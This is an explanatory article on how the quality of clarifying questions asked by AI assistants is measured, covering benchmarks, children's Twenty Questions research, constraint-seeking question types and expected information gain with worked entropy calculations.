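# Measuring the quality of questions asked by AI systems

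## What it means to measure a question

AI assistants often receive requests that are too unclear or incomplete to carry out. The assistant can guess, or it can ask a clarifying question to find out what the user wants or to get a fact the user left out. Researchers who build and test these assistants have taken most of their measures of question quality from psychology, where researchers had already spent decades scoring questions asked by children and adults.

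Suppose a user writes, "Book us a table for dinner on Friday at the Italian place." The assistant could ask how many people are coming, whether the user means lunch or dinner, or whether the user prefers red or white wine. Only the first question is useful. The answer to the second would teach the assistant nothing, because the user has already said "dinner". The answer to the third would be new information, but it wouldn't change the booking.

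In arithmetic, the difference between a useful question and a redundant one is exact. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gives a problem in which Janet had some eggs, ate one, and wants to know how many she has now. As an equation, this is y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1. Asking how many eggs she ate (x₁) is redundant because the problem already states it, while asking how many she started with (x₀) provides the value needed to find y. Tasks such as booking a dinner don't come with equations, and much of the work on measuring questions looks for a substitute.

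### Ambiguous and underspecified requests

If the user likes two Italian restaurants, the dinner request is also ambiguous, because "the Italian place" could mean either one. The missing number of guests makes the request underspecified, which means that everyone understands what the user wants but nobody can do it without one more fact.

Li and colleagues place ambiguity and underspecification at different stages. A solver first has to turn words into a problem, and an ambiguous request yields several candidate problems, each of which has an answer. An underspecified request yields one problem, which has no answer until somebody supplies the missing value. A typical ambiguous request in *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) is "Who wins at the end of friday night lights?", where the user may mean the film, the book or the television series. The two categories can overlap, as Zhang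 and Choi also count "When did west germany win the world cup?" as ambiguous, though its meaning is clear and it only fails to specify the tournament. Such cases made up 44% of the ambiguous questions in their question-answering data.

The distinction matters in practice because a missing fact is harder to spot than an ambiguity. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that the competing readings of an ambiguous request are visible in its text, while nothing in the text shows that a fact is missing. A model can invent a value for that fact and answer with full confidence. In a long conversation, the invented value then affects every later turn, and the user may discover it only in the final answer, if at all.

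### The four parts of asking

An assistant that asks questions must notice that something is missing, choose what to ask, stop asking at the right time, and use the answer. It can do well at one of these and badly at another.

Language models can notice that facts are missing without being able to identify which ones they need. Huang and colleagues tested this with logic puzzles from which they had removed between one and four facts. When asked how many facts were missing, the models chose "none" for only 0.6% of the puzzles. But when they had to pick the smallest set of facts that would settle a puzzle, no model was right more than 40% of the time with two facts missing. The first result probably overstates how well models notice missing facts, since the question hints that some are missing. Without such a hint, models ask much less. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate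 a computer for simulated users, the users left some requirements unsaid, mostly in tasks that called for finding information. Only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of those tasks.

A model can stop asking questions too soon or too late, and *When and What to Ask* (2026) scores these errors separately. One measure is the share of final answers that the model gave after settling every required point; a low share means it answers too soon. For a collection that mixes vague and clear tasks, the paper also reports how often a model asks about the vague ones and how often it answers the clear ones straight away. A model that always asks would score perfectly on the vague tasks and zero on the clear ones.

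The asker must then use the reply. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents that asked about a requirement the user had left out of an information task went on to meet it in 10 of 33 cases. Agents working from the original request met the same requirements 61% of the time. The simulated users may explain some of the failures, because 78% of their answers added details absent from the task and 9% contradicted it.

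Psychologists divide the process in roughly the same way. *Question-asking in childhood* (Ronfard, Zambrana and colleagues, 2018) divides children's questioning into initiation, formulation, expression, and response evaluation with follow-up. Initiation corresponds to noticing, formulation covers both what to ask and how to phrase it, and follow-up includes stopping. Expression, the decision whether to voice the question, has no counterpart among the four parts above. It depends on who is likely to know the answer and on whether asking would be embarrassing or out of place. A test that supplies a single, always willing answerer and no penalty for asking does not measure this decision.

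### Why the final answer is a poor measure

A score that judges questions by their outcome, such as whether the assistant booked the right table, mixes all four parts and can also be raised by luck.

Al Bateh and Saab (2026), in *MIRA-Math*, built 2,310 mathematical problems that each lack exactly one necessary fact. The model under test asks for the fact in its own words. A second language model holds the fact and may only hand it over, if the request matches, or decline. Because the transcripts show whether the fact ever arrived, Al Bateh and Saab could sort the failures. These are the results for three models that saw no worked examples beforehand:

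| Model | Never got the fact | Got the fact, wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.5-flash | 12.6% | 38.5% | 49.0% |
| Grok-4.20 | 23.1% | 26.6% | 50.3% |
| Gemma-4 | 18.7% | 7.5% | 73.9% |

On final answers alone, gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.20 look like equals. In fact Grok-4.20 failed to get the missing fact nearly twice as often, and gemini-2.5-flash more often got it and then botched the mathematics. Gemma-4 beat both by more than twenty points although it obtained the fact less often than gemini-2.5-flash did. A developer who wanted a better asker and went by the right-hand column would pick the wrong model. (The first column is not a pure measure either, since the model that holds the fact sometimes misjudges a request.)

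A model can also answer correctly without asking any questions. Huang and colleagues gave a 30-billion-parameter model the multiple-choice cases of MediQ, a medical test designed to make models question a patient, but did not let it ask any. From the opening information alone, it chose the right option in 58% to 69% of cases, depending on the part of the test. With the complete patient record it reached 86% to 91%, so most of the attainable score required no questions.

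Agents that act for a user show this more clearly. In *EgoUseBench*, Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested agents that see what the user sees, through a wearable camera, and carry out requests on shopping, video and map websites. In 28 of the tasks, the request fitted more than one thing in view, and one question to the user would have cleared it up. Four models succeeded in 78 of 112 attempts at these tasks. Chen and colleagues read through the successes and found that in 69 of them the agent had guessed, choosing while at least two candidates that called for different choices were still open. The models asked the user a question in only 3 of the 112 attempts, all of which succeeded after a clarifying reply. Many of the guesses may have been sensible, but we can learn almost nothing from the 70% success rate about how well these models ask questions.

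### Hypotheses, beliefs and bits

A researcher needs a description of what the asker does not know to score a question separately from how the asker uses the answer. The usual description starts from a hypothesis space, the set of possibilities that the asker is trying to tell apart. For the dinner booking, these might be the party sizes from one to eight. The probabilities that the assistant gives each size before asking are its prior belief, and the answer changes them into its posterior belief. If all eight sizes are equally likely at first and the assistant learns that the party is larger than four, the probability of each size from one to four drops to zero, and the probability of each of the other four rises from 1/8 to 1/4.

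Entropy puts a number on how uncertain such a belief is. For hypotheses with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

measured in bits. With N equally likely hypotheses the formula shrinks to H = log₂ N. Eight equally likely options are therefore 3 bits, four are 2 bits, and a single remaining option is 0 bits. A yes-or-no question that splits equally likely options down the middle removes exactly one bit, so three such questions are enough for eight options.

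The amount of uncertainty a question can remove depends on how likely each option is, as well as on how many options there are. Suppose the user nearly always dines with one friend, and the assistant puts 93% on a party of two and 1% on each of the other seven sizes. The entropy is only about 0.56 bits, so a question can remove far less uncertainty than if all eight sizes were equally likely. Language has many cases like this. "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, as Zhang and Choi observe, but hardly anyone who says it means that, and an assistant that asked which Boston would be a nuisance.

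How much uncertainty a question removes can depend on the answer. *How basic-level objects facilitate question-asking in a categorization task* gives an example with 15 equally likely animals, 5 of which can fly. The prior entropy is log₂ 15, or 3.91 bits. If the answer to "Can this animal fly?" is yes, 5 animals remain and the entropy falls by about 1.6 bits, to 2.32. If the answer is no, 10 animals remain and it falls by only about 0.6 bits, to 3.32. Anyone scoring the question must therefore decide whether to use the answer it received or all the answers it could have received.

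A more basic choice is what to put in the hypothesis space. If the assistant thinks red and white wine are equally likely, the answer to the wine question removes one bit of uncertainty about the wine but none about the size of the party. An entropy score only measures uncertainty over the possibilities listed in the hypothesis space, so the wine question can get a high score or zero depending on what the list includes.

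### Twenty Questions

Much of the research avoids this difficulty by using a game in which the list is given. In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of something and the others try to identify it with at most twenty yes-or-no questions. People have played it since at least the 1780s. Twenty questions that each halve the possibilities exactly would single out one object among 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. The questions need not be about the object itself. A Polish television version from the 1960s went off the air after two mathematicians began halving the alphabet to find the target word's place in it.

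Psychologists like the game because questions are otherwise hard to study. A game fixes the goal and, in stricter versions, the set of possibilities. Sasson-Lazovsky, Pnueli and Kenett (2025) note in *Spot the spy* that there is little experimental work on question-asking, and suspect this is because questions are hard to collect and assess. In their variant, players question a chatbot to find a spy in a crowded room.

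*How to Help Young Children Ask Better Questions?* (Ruggeri, Walker and colleagues, 2021) describes a controlled game in which 125 children aged four to six looked at 16 monster cards and had to find out which kind of monster switched on a music machine. The monsters fell into two groups of eight by pattern, four groups of four by shape and eight pairs by colour, so the experimenters knew how many monsters any question covered. Children started with ten tokens, gave up one for each question and exchanged any left over for stickers. The experimenter answered "no" every time until only one pair was left, so no child could win early on a lucky guess, and the number of questions a child needed depended only on how good the questions were.

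AI researchers have adopted the game for much the same reasons. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) acknowledges that it looks like a toy but calls it an ideal setting for testing how language models ask questions over several turns. In *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026) use the world's 40 most populous cities as the possible targets, so the entropy at the start is log₂ 40, or 5.32 bits. One language model asks questions, another answers, and a third removes the cities that each answer excludes. If the target is not in Asia, for example, it removes all the Asian cities. Each question's score is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it is answered, so a game of ten questions yields ten scores as well as a win or a loss.

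Researchers can also keep the questions from a finished game and change the player. Huang and colleagues gave the same completed dialogues to several models and asked each to name the target. Some models identified it more reliably than others, and because the questions and answers were identical, the difference can only come from how the models used that evidence.

### Four views of a good question

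Even when the possibilities are listed, researchers disagree about what deserves a high score. Some score a question by its type, and prefer one about a feature that several hypotheses share ("Is it a fruit?") to one that tests a single hypothesis ("Is it the apple?"). Others calculate how much they can expect the answer to reduce entropy. A third group checks whether the reply supplies information the task needs, such as the number of guests but not the choice of wine. A fourth relies on human judges, who may care about things the other scores omit, such as whether the user could answer at all. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of clarification in software engineering, gives the example of "What is the internal state of the cache manager?", which may seek useful information but which a typical user cannot answer.

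## A good question is of the right type

A question's type is its easiest feature to see, and it has a large effect on the length of a game. If 42 pictures are on a table, each equally likely to be the answer, a player who names them one at a time will need (42 + 1)/2, or 21.5, questions on average, while a player who halves the remaining pictures every time will need five or six.

The psychologists Frederic Mosher and Joan Hornsby based a scoring scheme on this difference in "On asking questions", a chapter of *Studies in cognitive growth* (Bruner, Olver and colleagues, 1966). They called a question about a shared feature "constraint-seeking" and argued that it narrows the possibilities whatever the answer is. For example, the answer to "Is it a tool?" either leaves only the tools or removes them all. A "hypothesis-scanning" question tests a single hypothesis, so it removes very little unless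 the guess is right. Scoring each question by its type also prevents lucky guesses from affecting the score.

### Pictures on a table and a car off the road

Mosher and Hornsby showed 90 boys from a school near Boston 42 coloured drawings of familiar things, such as a doll, a garage and an umbrella. Thirty of the boys were about six years old, thirty about eight and thirty about eleven. *Experimental Studies of 9-15 Year Old Children's Use of Categorisation* (Bartley, 1982) reports that only five of the six-year-olds asked any constraint-seeking questions, compared with 26 of the eight-year-olds and all of the eleven-year-olds. After a broad question, the eight-year-olds tended to ask about single pictures next, while the eleven-year-olds more often asked a second, narrower question about a group. The six-year-olds needed 26 questions on average to find the target picture, the eight-year-olds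 15 and the eleven-year-olds 11.

In a second game, the boys could ask at most ten questions. Eleven six-year-olds, twelve eight-year-olds and sixteen eleven-year-olds found the target in time. The limit had not led any age group to ask more constraint-seeking questions. Mosher and Hornsby suspected that the youngest boys did well because the target was the doll, a popular guess. If so, scoring the boys by their wins would overstate the youngest boys' skill at asking questions.

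Another of their games had no pictures and no list of possibilities. The experimenter told 77 boys aged six to eleven that a man's car had gone off the road and hit a tree, and they had to find out why. The answer was that it had been raining and the car skidded on a curve. Younger boys asked about specific explanations, such as whether the man had swerved to avoid an animal, while older boys asked broader questions, such as whether the accident had something to do with the weather.

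Mosher and Hornsby then asked the boys how they had thought of their questions. Few of the younger boys could answer, but almost all the older ones described a system, and half of them mentioned starting with broad questions. *Children adapt their questions to achieve efficient search* (Ruggeri and Lombrozo, 2015) quotes one boy who first checked the road, the weather, the car and the person, and then divided whichever was at fault: "I group them smaller and smaller till I get to the point." The boys' descriptions match the types of question they asked, which is good evidence that the labels reflect something real about how children think.

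### Questions that only sound general

In the picture game, a constraint-seeking question had to refer to at least two pictures, so that a "yes" could not end the game. Mosher and Hornsby used a separate code, pseudo-constraint, for questions such as "Does it have a sail?" when the array contained only one sailboat. Such a question mentions a feature, as a constraint-seeking question does, but the feature fits only one picture, so the question is equivalent to asking "Is it the sailboat?"

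Mistaking pseudo-constraints for constraint-seeking questions inflates the scores of skilled askers most. Ruggeri and Lombrozo gave children and young adults ten cards, each with a possible reason why a man was late for work, and had them find the true one with yes-or-no questions. Pseudo-constraints made up 3% of the questions from the youngest group, aged about seven, and 24% of those from the young adults, aged about 17. Truly constraint-seeking questions made up 23% of the youngest group's questions and 51% of the young adults'. A coder who went by wording alone would have raised those scores to 26% and 75%.

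A question's correct label can also change during a game. In one version, two of the ten reasons were that a dog had bitten the man and that a dog had chased him. "Does it have something to do with a dog?" is constraint-seeking while both reasons are possible, but becomes a pseudo-constraint once an answer rules one out. The coder therefore has to keep track of which reasons are still possible.

Even a perfect player's questions are not all constraint-seeking, because the last one has to name a single object. A player who halves 16 objects with every question asks about eight of them, then four, then two, then one, so three of the four questions (75%) are constraint-seeking. A share of 70% in such a game may be nearly as good as possible, and a share of 100% would mean that the player never named an object.

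### How the shares change with age

Later studies mostly agree that children ask more constraint-seeking questions as they grow up, but disagree about when this change happens. *How basic-level objects facilitate question-asking in a categorization task*, by Ruggeri and Feufel, used 20 cards with the names of animals or professions. Herwig (1982) tested children from preschool upwards, and Denney gave the original 42 pictures to 304 children in a series of experiments in the 1970s.

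| Study | What the players had to find | Share of constraint-seeking questions |
|---|---|---|
| Herwig | An object | Preschool: 0–5%; first grade: 10%; second grade: 17% |
| Denney | A picture | Age 6: about 5%; age 10: about 50% |
| Ruggeri and Feufel | An animal or profession | Age 7: 22%; age 10: 41%; adults: 72% |
| Ruggeri and Lombrozo | The reason for being late | Age 7: 23%; age 10: 20%; age 17: 51% |

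(The range for Herwig's preschoolers reflects two later summaries. Ruggeri, Sim and Xu, in *Why is Toma late to school again?*, report that all their questions were hypothesis-scanning, while Ruggeri and colleagues, in their study with the monster cards, put it at about 95%.)

Ten-year-olds ask far more constraint-seeking questions than younger children in two of these studies, but no more than seven-year-olds when the task is to explain why a man was late. The shares in that task were low partly because, for half of the players, some reasons were much more likely than others, which makes testing a single reason more sensible. But even when all ten reasons were equally likely, the shares were only 32%, 27% and 59%.

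The material probably explains more. Mosher and Hornsby's eight-year-olds performed like the eleven-year-olds when they had pictures in front of them, but like the six-year-olds when they had to explain the car accident. Ruggeri and Feufel found a similar effect across all ages. In their study, 59% of questions about animals were constraint-seeking, compared with 45% of those about professions. The sample matters too, because the older boys in the Boston study had average IQs of about 120 and may have made the change earlier than most children do.

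At the early extreme, Ruggeri, Sim and Xu describe an experiment by Legare and colleagues (2013) in which even four-year-olds mostly asked effective constraint-seeking questions. But the children could ask only one question about a single card, so they had little opportunity to do anything else. At the other extreme, the review by Ruggeri and colleagues gives a share of 80% for fifth graders, who are about ten. This is hard to reconcile with the 41% and 20% in the two 2015 studies, both of which the review cites.

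### Choosing a question and producing one

Children do better when they choose between questions than when they produce their own. Ruggeri, Sim and Xu report that when Herwig offered children a choice between a constraint-seeking and a hypothesis-scanning question, five-year-olds chose the constraint-seeking one 46% of the time, although they had produced none themselves. First and second graders chose it about 60% of the time, while less than 20% of the questions they produced were constraint-seeking.

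Five-year-olds chose the constraint-seeking question 46% of the time. A child picking at random between two questions would choose it half the time, so this is no evidence that five-year-olds recognised the better type. Only the first and second graders did better than chance, and not by much.

Ruggeri and Feufel provide better evidence. In each round, players chose from six questions, two of which were constraint-seeking, so random choice would pick a constraint-seeking question 33% of the time. Seven-year-olds picked one 48% of the time, ten-year-olds 69% and adults 94%. All three figures are more than 20 percentage points higher than in the game where players made up their own questions.

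Part of the gap comes from the design, because the choosing game stopped after three questions, before players reached the point where they could only ask about single objects. That could account for most of the adults' improvement from 72% to 94%. It matters much less for the seven-year-olds, who asked nearly eight questions per game when they made up their own, so one such question at the end had little effect on their share.

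### What drives the change

To ask a constraint-seeking question, a child has to find a feature that some of the candidates share, sort the candidates by it and know a word for the group. Ruggeri and Feufel tested the first step by showing some players cards with general names, such as "dog", and others cards with specific names, such as "Dalmatian". Both groups could ask "Does it have four legs?", but 58% of questions were constraint-seeking with general names and 43% with specific ones.

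A second experiment suggests why. Ruggeri and Feufel asked people to list features that distinguish one animal or profession from the others. When the names were general, 40% of the features they listed also applied to some of the others, compared with 5% when the names were specific. "Dalmatian" makes people think of spots, which don't help sort the other animals. When players only had to choose from ready-made questions, the names no longer made a difference.

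Finding shared features cannot fully explain the change with age, though. Seven-year-olds listed fewer features than older children and adults, but the proportion of shared features did not differ reliably between the age groups. The younger children also made worse choices from the ready-made lists, where they didn't have to find any features, so they must have had some trouble judging which questions were useful.

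Planning is another candidate. Mosher and Hornsby thought that constraint-seeking takes fewer questions but more mental work, because the player has to form a plan and organise the possibilities. An experiment by Siegler (1977), which Bartley reviews, shows that keeping to a plan is hard even at 13 or 14. The players had to find one of 24 letters or numbers, for which five good questions are enough. Among those who started with letters in random order, players given ordinary instructions averaged 14.0 questions, while those told to plan ahead and given three minutes to write down questions averaged 9.9. Nearly all of the second group began with a planned question, but at some point they ran out of planned questions or dropped the plan, and then never went back to it.

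Children may also change their approach because of how the current one is going. Thornton (1993), in *Constraints on Change in Children's Problem-Solving*, watched children aged four to ten play Twenty Questions. Factors specific to a child's current strategy were central to triggering a change, and the child's existing skill determined the direction of that change.

Bartley doubts that children switch question types to ask fewer questions. In Denney's experiments, the share of constraint-seeking questions rose about tenfold between the ages of six and ten, while the number of questions per game showed no clear trend. Bartley suggests that older children have a general tendency to think in categories, and that few of them think the aim of the game is to ask as few questions as possible. Because the name "constraint-seeking" implies a motive, Bartley prefers the terms "category" and "particular"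 questions.

Research on old people also suggests that the type of question someone asks can reflect habit more than ability. Denney and Denney (1974) studied 42 people aged 70 to 90 who had asked no constraint-seeking questions. Those who watched an experimenter ask such questions soon did as well as a group of middle-aged women had in an earlier study. The Denneys' explanation is that the participants already had the strategy but had little use for it in their daily lives, which is plausible given how quickly they improved.

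### Teaching children to ask

Children can learn to produce the right type of question more easily than they can learn to use it well. Denney (1975) had children take turns with an adult who asked only constraint-seeking questions. In one version the adult just played. In another, the adult thought aloud, naming the pictures that a question would cover and, after the answer, the pictures it had eliminated. Both versions led children to ask more constraint-seeking questions, but only thinking aloud reduced the number of questions they needed. Bartley gives these totals for two games, with twelve children in each age group:

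| Age | Before training | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 34 | 22 | 24 |
| 8 | 34 | 21 | 21 |
| 10 | 26 | 16 | 20 |

Ruggeri and colleagues summarize Denney's work less favorably, reporting that six-year-olds did not change and that the older children's gains were gone after a week. They describe adults giving examples of questions, so they may have had the less effective kind of training in mind. Other attempts have also had mixed results. In Courage (1989), direct instruction helped five-year-olds but not four- or seven-year-olds. *Accelerating children's question-asking performance* studied boys in grades 1, 3 and 5. Watching a model worked best in grade 1, while in grade 5 it made no difference which of three treatments the boys received.

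Bartley tried to teach children to halve the display by position ("Is it in the top half?"), a method that needs no categories. The teaching had very little success with children of 9, 12 and 15 in individual sessions. It worked much better, though not for everyone, when Bartley had two school classes use the method in competitive games. This fits the idea that children need a reason to use fewer questions as well as a technique for doing so.

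Naming the useful features may be enough to help small children. In the monster game, Ruggeri and colleagues told some of the four- to six-year-olds that the answer could depend on pattern, shape or colour. Questions about a single colour, which covered only two of the 16 monsters, fell from 78% to 62% of the total. But 41% of the children who had this help still began with a colour. They gained mostly by avoiding the narrowest questions, and did not adopt the best order, which was pattern, then shape, then colour.

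### Reusing old questions

A child who has just watched an adult ask "Is it a tool?" may repeat the question without having learned any strategy. *Seeking New Information With Old Questions* (Liquin, Rhodes and Gureckis, 2025) studied how often people build questions from earlier ones. Adults and children aged five to ten saw a row of three cartoon monsters with some of the heads and legs hidden. They could ask one question, with a one-word answer, to learn as much as possible about the hidden parts.

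Liquin and colleagues translated each question into a small computer program so differences in wording wouldn't matter. They counted a later question as reuse if it had the same program with different values filled in. "Does a dog bark?" reuses "Does a cow moo?" because both are about whether a certain animal makes a certain sound. "Does an ostrich make the same sound as a robin?" is a new question that combines part of the old one with a comparison.

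Both children and adults reused and recombined questions, including ones they had seen someone else ask, and children did so more than adults in some cases. People reused a question more often when it was informative about the monsters now in front of them, but how informative it had been before had no detectable effect.

This makes a type score harder to interpret, because a constraint-seeking question may come from a plan to divide the possibilities or from memory. People reuse questions selectively, so a reused question can still be a good choice. But a scorer who wants to know whether an asker can generate good questions should use material for which the earlier questions don't work.

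### Scoring AI by type

The labels are attractive for testing AI because they require so little. A coder has to know which possibilities remain and which of them a question covers, but needs no estimate of how likely each one is. People who apply the labels also agree closely. Two coders independently labelled the questions about the late worker, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.953. (Kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance, and 1 is perfect.)

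That figure comes from a task with ten printed reasons, where it was usually obvious which ones a question covered. Bartley found this much harder to tell with coloured pictures. A child who asks "Is it red?" may have a different set of objects in mind from the experimenter, so even a "yes" or "no" can mislead. Bartley made a display of numbers to avoid the problem. The problem would be worse in a task like the one in *Re-Search* (2026), where a language model asks yes-or-no questions to discover the idea behind a research paper and has to come up with the candidates itself. Coders could still separate broad questions from specific guesses in such a task, as Mosher and Hornsby did for the car accident, but they could not reliably spot pseudo-constraints without a list of candidates.

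A sequence of labels also shows how an asker went about the task, which a win or a loss does not. One of Bartley's nine-year-olds, Sharon, had to find a number in a grid of four columns. She asked about the first, second and third columns, got a "yes" for the third, and then guessed 31, which was wrong, and 13, which was right. Her first three questions are labeled constraint-seeking and her last two hypothesis-scanning, so we can see that she worked systematically until she found the column and then started guessing. A developer who found the same pattern in a model's transcripts would know which part of its questioning to improve.

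Researchers can also use the labels to check whether a model follows its own advice. In *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025), a GPT model wrote a policy for Twenty Questions based on its experience with the game. The policy was to start with "broad, high-level questions that eliminate major categories" and refine them gradually, much as the older boys described their approach in 1966. Models are trained on a lot of text about Twenty Questions, so a good description of strategy is weak evidence of good play, and the labels on the model's actual questions are better evidence.

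Mosher and Hornsby designed the scheme for yes-or-no questions, so it doesn't cover some clarifying questions. "How many people are coming?" is neither constraint-seeking nor hypothesis-scanning, although it may be what an assistant booking a table should ask. The labels also don't distinguish a question about 2 of the 42 pictures from a question about 21 of them. Both are constraint-seeking, but the second is far more useful when all the pictures are equally likely. If one picture is very likely, asking about it can be more useful than the hypothesis-scanning label suggests.

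## A good question is expected to remove the most uncertainty

Expected information gain (EIG) measures how much uncertainty a question should remove on average. If one of 42 pictures is the target and each is equally likely, a yes-or-no question that is true of 21 pictures has an EIG of 1 bit, while one that is true of only two has an EIG of 0.28 bits. EIG combines the measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 with the statistician Dennis Lindley's 1956 proposal to value an experiment by how much uncertainty it is expected to remove.

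### Calculating the expected gain

The asker doesn't know in advance which answer will come, so EIG averages over the possible answers and weights each by its probability. In the example of the 15 animals, 5 of which can fly, the entropy is 3.907 bits before the question, 2.322 bits after a "yes" and 3.322 bits after a "no". A "yes" has a probability of 5/15 and a "no" has a probability of 10/15, which leaves two steps:

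1. The expected entropy after the question is (5/15 × 2.322) + (10/15 × 3.322) = 2.989 bits.
2. The expected gain is 3.907 − 2.989 = 0.918 bits.

(The worked example in *How basic-level objects facilitate question-asking in a categorization task* arrives at 0.93 because of rounding.) For any question q with possible answers a, the formula is

EIG(q) = H(before) − Σ P(a) × H(after a).

There is a shortcut if the answerer never makes mistakes. Suppose n hypotheses are equally likely and the true answer is "yes" for a share p of them. A "yes" leaves pn hypotheses, which have an entropy of log₂ n + log₂ p. A "no" leaves (1 − p)n hypotheses, which have an entropy of log₂ n + log₂(1 − p). When we weight these two entropies and subtract them from log₂ n, every log₂ n cancels and the result is

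EIG = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The expected reduction in uncertainty equals the entropy of the answer, written H(p). The less sure the asker is of the answer, the more they can expect to learn from it. The formula also works when the hypotheses are not equally likely, as long as p is the total probability of those for which the answer is "yes".

An error-free yes-or-no question is therefore worth at most 1 bit, which it reaches when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. A question whose answer the asker already knows is worth 0. With 16 equally likely objects, the values in between are:

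| Objects the question covers | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.34 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 |

The gain falls slowly near the middle. The question about flying splits the animals 5 to 10 and still gets 92% of the maximum.

If all hypotheses are equally likely, players can find the best question without logarithms by picking the one that splits the hypotheses most evenly. Nelson, Meder and Jones (2018), in *Towards a theory of heuristic and optimal planning for sequential information search*, prove that simple rules can find the highest-scoring question in several situations. This may be why measures like EIG often predict people's choices well, even though people are unlikely to compute entropies in their heads.

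### Open questions and limited budgets

A question with more than two possible answers can have an EIG of more than 1 bit. If party sizes from one to eight are equally likely, "How many people are coming?" has an EIG of 3 bits, as much as three yes-or-no questions that each rule out half of the remaining possibilities. EIG can therefore score clarifying questions that are neither constraint-seeking nor hypothesis-scanning.

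*Re-Search* also includes a proof that a conversation of T questions, each with k possible answers, provides at most T × log₂ k bits about the solution. The total is the sum of the information each answer adds to the earlier ones. No answer can add more than its own entropy, which is at most log₂ k. The limit holds even if answers are unreliable or the asker adapts each question to the previous answers, provided that the asker has no hidden access to the solution. An extra question may add no information.

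*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) gave language models log₂ N yes-or-no questions to identify one of N documents, or ten questions for 1,024 documents. That is just enough if every question splits the remaining documents in half, so the models could never make up for an uneven split. A question that selects a fifth of the documents provides 0.72 bits on average. Ten such questions provide only 7.2 of the 10 bits needed, which leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among about seven equally likely documents. The opening questions from Kimi K3 and GPT split the documents most evenly. These were also the only models that divided the documents by features of their words instead of by topic, and such features can be counted to get an exact half.

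The paper estimates each model's gain per question from its overall share of "yes" answers, which is convenient but can mislead. If a model asked only questions whose answers it already knew, and half of those answers were "yes", its estimated gain would be one bit per question even though it learned nothing.

### Unreliable answers

Answerers sometimes misread a question or give the wrong reply by mistake. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, allow for this in a version of the game Battleship, in which one player asks a partner yes-or-no questions to locate hidden ships. They assume that the partner gives the wrong answer with probability e. If the true answer is "yes" with probability p, the asker hears "yes" with probability

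p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

The entropy of the answer the asker will hear is therefore H(e + (1 − 2e)p). Part of this uncertainty comes only from the partner's mistakes, and it would remain even if the asker knew where every ship was. That part is H(e). Subtracting it leaves the information about the ships:

EIG = H(e + (1 − 2e)p) − H(e).

With e = 0, this is H(p) again. With e = 0.5, the answers are random and every question is worth 0 bits. Grand and colleagues set e to 0.1, based on how accurately GPT-5 answered questions in the game. The best possible question is then worth 1 − H(0.1) = 0.531 bits, so getting one answer in ten wrong removes almost half of the information. The value of the question about flying drops from 0.918 to 0.479 bits.

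The loss is so large because the asker can't tell which answers are wrong, so it can't fully rule out any animal. After hearing that the animal flies, the asker multiplies the probability of each flying animal by 0.9 and of each flightless animal by 0.1, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The ten flightless animals still have a combined probability of 18%.

Scores from studies that assume different error rates are therefore not comparable. An average of 0.50 bits per yes/no question, the best result in the Battleship study, is half the maximum if all answers are correct but 94% of the maximum if one in ten is wrong. Unreliable answers also make it useful to repeat a question. If the asker has heard "yes" to a question that split the possibilities evenly, asking again provides no information when answers are always correct. With e = 0.1, it provides 0.21 bits if the mistakes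 are independent, but an answerer who misunderstood the question once may well misunderstand it again.

Some questions have no clear answer, so when Huang and colleagues score games of Twenty Questions, they let the answerer say "pass" and use a softer version of the same update. After a "yes", they multiply each candidate's probability by 0.98 if "yes" is the right answer for it, by 0.02 if "no" is right, and by 0.5 if the question has no clear answer for it.

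### Comparing early and late questions

Late in a game, there may be less than 1 bit of uncertainty left to remove. If the asker is 90% sure that the target is the dog, and the cat is the only alternative, the entropy is 0.47 bits. "Is it the dog?" would settle the matter, yet its EIG is lower than that of many mediocre opening questions. Huang and colleagues correct for this by dividing the expected gain by the current entropy:

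normalised EIG = EIG / H(before).

The result is the share of the remaining uncertainty that the question should remove, which is 100% for the question about the dog.

Normalising instead gives early questions low scores. One of the candidate lists that Huang and colleagues use has 405 entries, or 8.66 bits, so a perfect yes-or-no question at the start scores only 12%. When two equally likely candidates are left, naming one scores 100%. A model's average over a game therefore depends partly on how many questions it asks near the end. Comparing each question with the best one then available would be fairer, but in an open-ended game someone would first have to find the best one.

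Huang and colleagues also checked their scores against human judgment. For each of 200 pairs of questions, an annotator chose the question that would better narrow down the candidates, and the choice matched the higher score 76.5% of the time. This is good evidence for EIG but not for normalising it. The two questions in each pair followed the same conversation, so dividing both scores by the same entropy could not change which was higher.

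### Expected and realised gain

Realised gain uses only the answer the asker received, so it is sensitive to luck. With 16 equally likely objects, "Is it the owl?" has an expected gain of 0.34 bits. The realised gain is 4 bits if the answer is yes, far more than the expected gain of any yes-or-no question, but only 0.09 bits if the answer is no.

Török, Stanciu and Ruggeri (2024), in *Children's information-search strategies*, compare three players who each have to find one of eight monsters. One halves the monsters every time, and the other two name them one by one, with good and bad luck. The averages per question are:

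| Player | Questions | Expected gain | Realised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the monsters | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Guesses, lucky | 2 | 0.57 | 1.50 |
| Guesses, unlucky | 7 | 0.75 | 0.43 |

Realised gain ranks the lucky guesser first, although both guessers use the same strategy, which is worse than halving. Expected gain correctly ranks the halving player first, but it gives the unlucky guesser a higher average than the lucky one. This is because a guess has a higher expected gain when fewer monsters remain, and the unlucky guesser made more of these late guesses. Török and colleagues therefore recommend taking the number of questions into account when comparing averages.

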